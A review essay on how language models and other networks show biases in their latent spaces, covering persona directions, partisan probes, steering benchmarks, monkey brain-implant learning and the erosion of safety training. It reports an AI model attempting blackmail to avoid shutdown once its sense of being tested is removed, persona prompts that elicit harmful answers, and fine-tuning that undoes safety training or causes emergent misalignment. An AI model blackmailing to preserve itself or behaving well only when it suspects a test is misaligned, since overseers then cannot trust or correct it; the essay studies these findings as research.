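Statistical bias is a systematic difference between a result and a reference value. If half of all films deserve a recommendation and a network recommends 70% of them, its recommendation rate is 20 percentage points too high. Whether a network is biased in this sense depends on the chosen reference.

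Inductive bias is a learner's tendency during training to reach some solutions before others that fit the data equally well. Without any inductive bias, a learner would have no basis for choosing between predictions for inputs it hasn't seen, so the bias is not a fault.

Social bias is a slant that someone judges to be unfair, for or against a group of people or a political side. It can exist without statistical bias. A network that perfectly predicts an employer's past hiring decisions has no statistical bias relative to those decisions, but if the employer discriminated, the network's predictions will reproduce that discrimination.

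Lampinen and colleagues consider whether "bias" is the right word for their finding about the variance of easy and hard features. The difference in variance reflects real differences in how the network computes the two features. They keep the word to describe a statistical bias in researchers' conclusions, since common methods of analysis lead researchers to overestimate the easy feature's importance.

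A report of a tendency in a latent space can show that the network has a default, a readable variable or a causal bias. A default is what the network does when the input doesn't specify what to do. A readable variable is something a probe can recover from the activations. A causal bias is a feature of the processing that makes certain outputs more likely, so altering it changes how often they occur.

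### An image generator and centred objects

In *GAN "Steerability" Without Optimization*, Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020) describe how training data limit image generators. If every object in the training images is in the centre, a walk through latent space typically can't shift an object very far without spoiling the picture. They credit this observation to Jahanian and colleagues. Nobody has tried every path, so one may still lead to an off-centre object.

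BigGAN, the generator used for most of the examples, takes a random vector, or code, drawn from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so the codes form a round cloud whatever the training images show. The preference for centred objects must therefore come from the weights that turn codes into pictures, even though it seems to be a clear case of a tendency in a latent space.

BigGAN's first layer turns part of the code into a coarse 4 × 4 grid, which later layers refine into an image. Moving the contents of the grid one cell to the right should move the object by about a quarter of the picture's width. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues calculate the vector $q$ that best approximates this move when added to the code, using only the first layer's weights and no images.

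A straight walk in direction $q$ eventually ruins the picture, so they also designed walks that slow down and stop:

$$z_{n+1} = Mz_n + q, \qquad z_\infty = (I - M)^{-1}q,$$

where $z_n$ is the code after $n$ steps and the matrix $M$ shrinks it a little each time. In one dimension, with $M = 0.8$ and $q = 1$, a walk from zero passes through 1, 1.8 and 2.44 and approaches 5. The endpoint should give the largest shift that the generator can manage without damage. It is an attractor, but it belongs to the walk that the researchers designed. The generator itself turns one code into one picture and has no rule for moving to another code.

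Image damage on a long walk is weak evidence about centring, because a straight walk in any direction ends at codes that the generator almost never received in training. The better test is whether images deteriorate sooner for shifts than for other changes. A more specific symptom is that a walk meant to enlarge an object may also pull it to the middle, since in many datasets close-ups are always centred while smaller objects can be anywhere.

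The generator therefore centres objects by default, and it probably has a causal bias that links size to position. It is statistically biased relative to photographs in general, but it may not be biased relative to its training images.

### The Assistant Axis

Chatbots also have a default character, the helpful assistant that answers when nobody has asked for another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five different instructions per role, and recorded its answers to 240 questions. Another language model removed the answers that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations in a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

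The role vectors varied most along a direction with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant was at most 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at one end, but at least 27% of the way in from either end on each of the next nine components. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors.

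This direction may be prominent partly because of the study's design. Many roles had two vectors, one from answers that stayed fully in character and one from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. Vectors built this way will vary in how strongly they reflect the assistant, whatever else they reflect.

Steering shows that later layers use the axis. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Lu and colleagues also tried prompts that assign the model a harmful character to get harmful answers. These worked 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without the character got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers.

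They also tested a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when an activation falls below a floor $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along it. If $v$ has length 1, the floor is 5 and $h$ is at position 3, the formula adds $2v$ to $h$. In Qwen and Llama, capping at several neighbouring layers cut harmful answers to these prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That figure may be a little high, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of test.

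So the axis can be read from the model and has causal effects, and the default has a definite position on it. But the axis doesn't explain why the model takes that position when nobody assigns it a role. Lu and colleagues ran the instruction-trained Gemma's answers through the base model, which has had no assistant training and doesn't answer as an assistant by default. The main components were nearly identical in the two models. Models with almost the same geometry can therefore have different defaults, which is strong evidence that the geometry doesn't contain the default.

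The default also only weakly constrains the activations. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end, but they drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the model's own nature. The content of the latest user message predicted a model's position well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted how far it had moved since its previous answer (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, whereas the next position of a ball in a valley depends on its current one.

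In one case they do refer to an "Assistant attractor". A prompt had made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information, but its activations returned to the assistant's range after several ordinary requests for explanations. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. But, as with recovery from steering, the text itself may have caused the return.

Position on the axis is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. It correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in Qwen's next turn. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues caution that the assistant may not correspond to a single straight direction, and that parts of it are probably in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

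### A partisan direction before and after training

If the default can change while the geometry stays the same, a network could also stop showing a political slant without losing it. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that this happened in Llama 3.1 8B. It compares the base model with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

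The partisan direction comes from a linear probe on layer 18 of the Instruct model. Tam trained it on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe scores a Republican tweet higher than a Democratic one 93.5% of the time. Tam then used the probe to score 84 unfinished sentences in both models, such as "Abortion access in America should be".

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
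| Lowest score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The base model's output often favored one side, and the side varied. It included statements that abortion access is a right and that "Medicare for All" is a disaster. The Instruct model's output described the topic and listed several perspectives.

Tam does not interpret the Instruct model's average score of 0.17 as a slight slant to the right, although positive scores on the probe's scale mean Republican. She broke the score down with a sparse autoencoder trained on the tweets, and 68% of it was a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The dictionary entry that contributed most responds to formal text with numbered points and cited sources, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. Other researchers have found a slant to the left by making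 chatbots agree or disagree with political statements, a format that rules out a balanced answer. The result therefore depends on the measurement, and can be a score on the Republican side, answers that lean left, or balanced text.

Tam concludes that the further training cut the causal connection between the partisan direction and the output. Five dictionary entries with recognisable political content were active for some sentences in the base model but none in the Instruct model. When she added two of these entries' directions during generation, the base model's text took on the corresponding slant, but the Instruct model's text stayed balanced.

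"Cut" is too strong, because in her earlier study, steering the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction reversed its political stance. At the same nominal strength, the whole direction moved the score by 12 points, while neither of the two political entries moved it by more than 1.5. Even 1.5 is about twenty times the spread of the model's normal scores. The model does resist steering, but a strong enough push overcomes that resistance. The comparison also relies on sample texts from 12 prompts, and Tam did not score the texts for slant.

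The claim that the partisan structure is the same in the base and Instruct models has a further problem. The probe was trained on the Instruct model, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. On average, the two models shared only 28% of the dictionary entries active for a sentence, so the activations changed as well as the way later layers use them. The most secure finding is that the Instruct model has both a balanced default and a readable partisan variable. A model can therefore have a balanced default and still contain partisan information, and finding a partisan direction in it doesn't prove that its answers have a social bias.

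### Directions that a model can put into words

The studies of personas and politics began with activations and then tested what later layers did with them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with the effect on later layers. For each token in the vocabulary, they looked for the direction that makes a model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They estimated it by averaging over a thousand prompts:

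$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}.$$

The fraction measures how much a small change to the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$ alters the last layer's activation at the same or a later token $t'$. Multiplying $J_l$ by the final map to token scores gives one direction per token. These directions describe dispositions by definition. An activation along the "spider" direction would make the model more likely, on average over contexts, to write "spider", even if the model never writes it in the present text.

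In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions.

These directions make up a small part of the activations. The researchers built a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part made of at most 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part held 6% to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to switch its choice to another item using each part at equal strength. The token part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

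This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the words a model produces. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a fairer test, and they showed a smaller but still large gap. The token directions changed the answer in 61% of trials, while the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers prevented the remainder from reactivating the token directions, it changed the answer in 6% of trials.

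Gurnee and colleagues compare the set of token directions to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the method, also says that the results neither demonstrate it nor rule it out.

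A variable in this workspace may affect one task and not another. The researchers gave the model eight passages without naming their language, and the direction for the language's name was active about equally often in all four tasks. When they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. So a successful probe for a direction doesn't show which tasks depend on it.

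In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Directions defined in the same way in the first third of the network got no such boost, so the definition alone doesn't explain the amplification. This is a causal bias in the processing, because equal displacements have unequal effects. It favours information that the model can put into words, whatever that information is about.

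A related experiment illustrates the difference between a forced choice and a preference. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's starting vector with a blend of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some proportion. The network settles on one interpretation, but the abruptness of the switch doesn't favor either country.

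The workspace can also hide a disposition. In a test scenario where blackmail would save the model from being shut down, Sonnet 4.5 attempted it in none of 180 runs, but remarked in 71% of them that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model made such remarks in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. They conclude that the model's recognition of the test had concealed a propensity to blackmail. That is plausible, but a disposition is what a model would do in different circumstances, and removing part of its activations also changes the model itself. A more direct test would be a scenario realistic enough that the unaltered model doesn't suspect anything.

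## What retraining changes easily and what it does not

If the film-review network had a weekday circle that no later layer used, the circle would still make it easier to train the network to name weekdays. A fair test of whether existing structure makes real behaviours easier to train needs two tasks that are equally difficult and differ only in whether the network's existing activity patterns can solve them. Neuroscientists have come closest to such a test, in experiments where monkeys moved a cursor using only their brain activity.

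### Two remappings of a brain implant

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded from the motor cortex of two rhesus macaques through implanted electrodes. A computer converted the activity of 85 to 91 neural units (one for each electrode) into the velocity of a cursor, which the monkey had to move from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The researchers wrote the conversion rule, so they could decide which activity patterns would succeed.

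The activity of all the units at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, much like an activation. Many units rise and fall together, so the points lie near a flat, ten-dimensional subspace, which Sadtler and colleagues call the intrinsic manifold. Each day they measured this subspace and set up an intuitive rule that the monkey could use well. Then they switched to one of two kinds of new rule.

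An example with two neurons illustrates the difference. Let $a$ and $b$ be their activities, each measured relative to its own average, and suppose the two always rise and fall by the same amount. The manifold is then the line $a = b$.

| Rule | Cursor velocity | Both neurons up by 1 | $a$ up by 1, $b$ down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive | $a + b$ | 2 | 0 |
| Within-manifold remapping | $-(a + b)$ | −2 | 0 |
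| Outside-manifold remapping | $a - b$ | 0 | 2 |

After the within-manifold remapping, the monkey can move the cursor right by lowering the activity of both neurons, which it already does to move left under the intuitive rule. After the outside-manifold remapping, none of its habitual activity patterns move the cursor. It has to raise one neuron's activity while lowering the other's, which it has never done. The real remappings were less extreme, and both kinds impaired performance by about the same amount at first.

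The monkeys generally regained good control of the cursor in the 42 sessions with a within-manifold remapping, but their performance stayed poor in the 54 sessions with an outside-manifold remapping. When the intuitive rule returned, they briefly did badly after a within-manifold remapping, a sign that they had to undo what they had learned. They had no such trouble after an outside-manifold remapping.

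Sadtler and colleagues checked whether the outside-manifold remappings were harder for some other reason. The within-manifold and outside-manifold remappings matched in the angle between the old and new rules and in how much individual neurons had to change the direction they responded to most. The monkeys' hands hardly moved in either case. For one monkey, they also matched the size of the space it would have to search for a solution. Given these checks, the manifold is the best predictor of what the monkeys could learn within a day.

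Martinez and Wang (2015), in *Structural constraints on learning in the neural network*, contrast this result with earlier research suggesting that the brain can learn almost any such rule. One reason for caution is that the manifold depends partly on the analysis. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties of the cortical neural circuits*, points out that methods for finding such subspaces rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Sadtler and colleagues' estimates of the manifold's dimension ranged from 4 to 16 on different days. They used 10 dimensions throughout, which fitted nearly as well as the best choice on every day.

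### More time, and a path that runs one way

The limit applied to a single day's practice. Oby and colleagues later trained monkeys on outside-manifold remappings for several days, introducing the new rule in stages. The animals began to produce new activity patterns that controlled the cursor, according to the researchers' summary in MindBlog's *Re-skilling the brain* (2019). Some of these patterns were unfamiliar combinations within the old manifold, and others were outside it.

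The monkeys could learn both kinds of remapping, but one took minutes to hours and the other took days. Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that a fast learning process adapts existing skills and a slow one builds new skills.

Oby and colleagues (2025) then tested whether monkeys could change the order in which activity patterns follow each other. They challenged the monkeys to produce a natural sequence of activity in reverse, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work. The monkeys could see on the screen what they had to do and would have earned a reward, but they couldn't do it. The University of Pittsburgh's *neural population activity is a one way highway* presents this as evidence that activity has to follow specific sequences.

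The intrinsic manifold can't explain this failure, because a natural sequence run backwards passes through the same patterns. The constraint is on dynamics, as if a circuit in the weekday loop could add 10° at every step but not subtract it. Kalaska describes a hypothesis that would explain this constraint, in which the motor cortex first settles into a starting state and its own dynamics then carry the activity along a fixed path.

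*Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025) describes the finding as a limit on rapid change. Outside-manifold remappings became learnable with several days of practice, so it would be premature to call the sequences permanent.

### When the error signal is exact

The monkeys could see where the cursor went, but not which neurons had sent it the wrong way. Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, tested whether this lack of information could explain the difference between the remappings. They trained a simulated recurrent network, in which units feed their activity back to one another, to reach targets with a cursor. Then they changed how the network's activity moved the cursor, as Sadtler and colleagues had done with the monkeys, and retrained the network.

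At first, each network received an exact correction for every unit, which no brain has. The corrections were calculated with the pseudo-inverse of the cursor rule, a matrix that converts an error in the cursor's velocity into the smallest change in activity that would fix it. Training compensated for both kinds of remapping equally well across twenty networks with different random starting weights. It changed the weights by about the same amount in both cases, although the changes for outside-manifold remappings were spread over slightly more dimensions.

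When Feulner and Clopath made the correction imperfect, either by adding an intermediate level of noise or by giving it to only some of the units, networks recovered better from within-manifold remappings than from outside-manifold ones.

The gap was widest when the network had to learn the corrections. Feulner and Clopath estimated them by regression, using how each unit's activity had varied with the cursor's movement. Six attempts at the task gave nearly as good an estimate as fifty for within-manifold remappings, but the method failed for outside-manifold remappings with any number of attempts up to fifty.

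The reason is that regression finds mostly what varies most. Suppose the shared activity of two neurons, $u$, varies ten times as much as the difference between them, $v$, and that a new rule moves the cursor by $0.1u + v$. The best correction changes $v$ ten times as much as $u$. Regression multiplies each contribution by the variance of the activity behind it, which is 100 for $u$ and 1 for $v$, and so gives

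$$0.1 \times 100 : 1 \times 1 = 10 : 1.$$

The estimated correction therefore changes $u$ ten times as much as $v$, although it should change $v$ more. This bias does much less harm in a within-manifold remapping, because the cursor depends on the activity that varies most.

Feulner and Clopath also tried to reach an outside-manifold rule in stages, through three intermediate rules. This worked if every stage began with a network trained with exact corrections. When each stage built on the network's own imperfect corrections, the network fell further behind each time and the method failed. The monkeys' success with staged training therefore still needs a fuller explanation.

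These simulations suggest that the difficulty may lie in the learning signal and not in the space of activity patterns, but they don't prove that the same is true of monkeys. The simulated network's activity changed under an outside-manifold remapping without improving its performance, whereas the monkeys went straight back to using the intuitive rule. Feulner and Clopath also cite an earlier simulation by Waernberg and Kumar in which outside-manifold learning took much larger weight changes. They attribute the disagreement to a different way of setting up the remapping.

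The learning signal isn't the only possible limit, either. Feulner and Clopath found the same gap when they sent exact corrections but allowed only a fraction of the connections to change, because the fixed connections held activity in the old manifold. (With every unit still receiving a correction, performance stayed fairly high even when only 20% of connections could change.)

Godin and Thivierge (2026) simulated a recurrent network in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*. They kept all the recurrent connections fixed and trained only the readout, the map from activity to output. Their learning rule tracks the subspace where most of the activity lies and adjusts the readout within it. Rotating the readout inside that subspace left performance largely intact once learning resumed, but rotating it out of the subspace raised the error, which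 grew with the angle.

Godin and Thivierge also built networks whose activity could not leave a subspace of a few dimensions, and found that these learned faster and with smaller weight changes. A learning rule like Feulner and Clopath's, with exact corrections, failed in such networks. Godin and Thivierge note that the rule was not designed for activity confined in this way. Still, the failure suggests that a perfect learning signal may not help if the network can't produce the required activity.

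Language models are trained with backpropagation, which calculates how the error on each example depends on every weight. This is closer to the exact corrections in Feulner and Clopath's simulations than to the conditions under which the monkeys learned. The simulations therefore give little reason to think that a language model's usual subspace strongly limits retraining when all its weights can change. LoRA allows far fewer kinds of change, so it might favour existing patterns more, but this is a guess based on networks of a very different kind.

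### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that language models favour old behaviour over new. It notes that a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, and proposes that models have a property called elasticity.

They call a model elastic if, after fine-tuning on a dataset $D_a$, a simple procedure with a much smaller dataset $D_b$ can bring it back to within a small distance of where it started. They divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original output distribution. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to that distribution quickly, and it returns faster the further fine-tuning has moved it.

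In their theoretical argument, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a token probability $p$ can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't store everything, so Ji and colleagues assume it stores the probabilities of only the first part of each response, averaged over all its training data. Larger datasets count for more in this average.

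According to a theorem by Ji and colleagues, adding a small third dataset worsens compression of the fine-tuning data about $k$ times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where $k$ is how many times larger the pretraining data are. If they are a thousand times larger, the model loses its fit to the fine-tuning data roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. Pulling stretches the stiffer spring less, and the larger dataset corresponds to the stiffer spring.

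The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If no response occurred in more than one dataset, a third dataset would dilute the other two in the same proportion, and the compressed length of each would increase equally. The large difference must therefore come from how responses overlap and from the assumed Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumed distribution the main limitation of their theory. The theorem also assumes that the model learned from all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, which is why a small dataset can change a model's behaviour at all.

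To test resistance, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later versions, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss (prediction error) in all 27 comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1, on losses between roughly 0.15 and 0.32.

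The measure behind this striking consistency is weak, because the loss depends on how predictable the answers are as well as on how easily the model changes. If a less trained model writes more predictable answers, training on them will give a lower loss even without any resistance. Ji and colleagues would need to subtract the predictability of each set of answers to rule this out.

The rebound experiments are more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. Models given more examples in the first stage began the second with higher scores, lost them faster, and ended up with lower scores than the others. Their higher starting scores may well explain the faster drop, but not the lower final scores. Scores also fell faster in larger versions of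 Qwen and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

Even so, the opposite examples train the model in a particular direction, so a model that has just trained on negative reviews may write them because of that training and not because it is reverting to its pretrained behavior. Harmless data on an unrelated subject would make a better test, since it doesn't directly train the model to be less safe. Ji and colleagues also say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

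### Harmless data that undo safety training

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, come closer to that test. They fine-tuned safety-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. In separate conditions, they chose the examples with the largest gradients (those that would change the weights most), the examples closest to the median, or examples at random. They measured how often attacks got harmful answers and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's outputs and those of its pretrained version.

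| Training examples | Attacks that worked, Qwen | Attacks that worked, Llama | Divergence from pretrained, Qwen | Divergence from pretrained, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% | not given | not given |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left the models closest to their pretrained versions. This is consistent with elasticity, since nothing in the data encouraged harmful answers. Limiting the size of each gradient did not prevent the damage, so larger training steps are not the only cause.

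But the examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks, while safety-trained models tend to answer at length. Learning to give short answers could by itself make a model's outputs more like those of its pretrained version and could suppress the longer wording of a refusal. Bach and colleagues sought more direct evidence by comparing the gradients with the direction in weight space from the safety-trained model back to the pretrained one. Large gradients pointed slightly more in that direction, but only in the final layer, where the cosines for Llama's feed-forward weights were 0.104 and 0.102. They call this evidence preliminary.

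It seems well established that fine-tuning on little data can undo safety training, and plausible that models then partly return to their pretrained behaviour. It is far less certain that this return follows a law like that of springs. Elasticity concerns datasets and outputs, so even strong evidence for it wouldn't show which directions or shapes in latent space are responsible.

### Bad advice that spreads

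A different kind of experiment does connect retraining to particular directions. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, fine-tuning a model to give bad advice on one narrow topic makes it malicious on unrelated topics too. If the topic is car repair, the examples fit both a model that gives bad advice only about cars and one that gives bad advice about everything. If training tends towards the broader solution, that is an inductive bias in the strict sense, because the broader solution fits the data no better than the narrow one.

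OpenAI has used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of misalignment after bad-advice training. The autoencoder has a dictionary of two million entries and was trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. OpenAI's researchers recorded how active each entry was on a small set of open-ended prompts before and after bad-advice training. In earlier work, they had looked at the entries whose activity rose most and found several that correspond to misaligned personas, or characters. Steering with these entries could make a normal model misaligned or a misaligned model normal again.

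OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 entries that fell most. Steering with some of them also made misaligned models behave well again. Many of the ten most effective entries respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer texts, although one responds to sad news and another to quotations in official announcements.

The entry that fell most was also the most effective. Adding its direction at every token brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, while incoherent answers also stayed below 1%. In conversations, this entry is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other entry is more active. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona feature. It resembles the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues found in other models, though nobody has shown that the two are the same.

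Many of the entries that could restore good behaviour had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when the researchers steered a normal model against them. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the bad behaviour and that the assistant features protect against it.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can work by strengthening or weakening existing features. The dictionary came from the base model, so its directions existed before the bad-advice training and even before GPT-4o became a chatbot. But the dictionary can describe a change only in terms of those directions, so if fine-tuning also created a new one, this method could easily have missed it. The steering results show that the old directions are enough to reverse the behaviour, but not that they account for all of the change.

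Emergent misalignment still has several possible explanations. The persona explanation is that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character the model already learned from pretraining text, because the advice is evidence about the character who gives it. The fall in the assistant features could be a second cause or just a consequence of adopting another character. OpenAI speculates that taking on any new persona involves suppressing the default one.

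Another possible explanation is elasticity, in which fine-tuning erodes the assistant training and the model returns towards its pretrained behavior. The fall in assistant features fits this well. But the model should then answer like the base model, so elasticity would explain the malicious answers only if the base model gives them at a similar rate. A third possibility is that the broad solution takes a smaller change to the weights than a narrow one, because the model would need extra machinery to restrict its bad advice to cars. One could test this by training a model on bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else, and measuring how much more training it needs to reach the same performance on cars as a model trained only on the bad car advice.

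### Ease and possibility

The evidence supports the neutral view much better on what training can achieve than on how easily it can do so. The monkeys eventually produced activity outside their usual manifold. Ji and colleagues trained the same base models to write either positive or negative reviews with a few thousand examples. Emergent misalignment begins when someone successfully trains a helpful model to give bad advice. A long prompt can rearrange a model's activations without changing any weights. With enough data and a method that optimises directly for the result, people can train models to behave in very different ways, and none of this evidence points to a behaviour that the shape of a latent space makes impossible.

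The claim that all behaviours are *equally* easy to install is much harder to defend. A small calculation illustrates how the two claims come apart. Suppose a linear readout has to learn to respond to one direction in latent space, and gradient descent adjusts its coefficient for that direction. After $t$ steps, the remaining error in the coefficient is

$$e_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, e_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the variance of the activations along the direction. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.5, the error falls below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same step size takes 919 steps. The readout can learn both directions perfectly, but one of them takes about 130 times as long.

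If the activations have zero variance along a direction, the readout's error along that direction never shrinks, because no input changes the activations along it. Training a full network can overcome this by changing the earlier layers so that their activations vary along that direction. When those layers are fixed, as in Godin and Thivierge's simulations, a task that would otherwise be hard can be impossible to learn.

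How easily a network learns a behaviour depends on the learning algorithm as much as on the activations. If we rescale both directions to have the same variance before training, both take 7 steps. Recursive least squares, the method that Feulner and Clopath mainly used, does a similar rescaling, which may partly explain why their networks learned both remappings equally well. With a more biologically plausible algorithm, outside-manifold learning was slightly slower even with exact corrections.

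Sadtler and colleagues' design, applied to language models, could give better evidence than we now have about what retraining changes easily. Researchers could define two new tasks from a model's own activations, one that depends on directions in which the activations vary a lot and one that depends on directions in which they barely vary. They would match the tasks for initial error, fine-tune copies of the model on each task, and count the examples needed to learn it. Repeating this with LoRA and with all the weights trainable would show how much of any difference in those counts comes from LoRA's limits on what training can change.

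## What each view implies for controlling a model

People can change what a model does by retraining it, putting instructions in the prompt, or steering its activations. The neutral and structured views lead to different predictions about steering. On the neutral view, equal displacements have equal effects, so one steering vector should work from any starting activation, and doubling its strength should double its effect. On the structured view, later layers depend on the shape that activations form, so the same vector should have different effects from different starting activations, and people need to know something about the shape to steer well.

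The weekday circle illustrates the difference. With evenly spaced days, a radius of 1 and Monday at 0°, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Monday moves the activation one day forward, but adding it to Friday, on the other side of the circle at 206°, moves the activation back to an angle of 165°, close to Thursday.

### How well fixed vectors perform

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, and the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength using five of the instructions and tested it on the other five.

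A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

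| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small change to the activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a single steering vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
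| Coefficients of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won clearly. The difference of averages, which is the usual steering vector, got about a quarter of its score.

It would be a mistake to blame this result on curvature. ReFT-r1 also adds one vector in a straight line, but it trains that vector to make the example texts more probable, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of averages. At layer 10 of the smaller model it reached 0.633, close to LoRA's 0.637 and not far below prompting's 0.698. Much of the usual vector's weakness therefore comes from its direction. (The gap to prompting is much wider in the larger model, where prompting scored above 1.07 and ReFT-r1 at most 0.63.)

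The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. This fits Yao and colleagues' proof that no conversion between detection vectors and steering vectors works in all coordinates.

The results suggest that a vector does not work at every strength. With every method, answers became less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength first raised the presence of the concept and then lowered it.

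The poor ranking of sparse autoencoders is less certain. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written labels for dictionary entries, and they acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the low scores. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma 2 9B, using material from Stack Exchange forums.

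### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measures how far a vector shifts a model's preference between two answers, using 250 items to make each vector and 500 others to test it. The average shift was in the intended direction for every type of prompt used to make the vectors, but 29% to 43% of the items shifted the opposite way, depending on the prompt type. About half the items shifted the opposite way on the six least steerable sets of questions.

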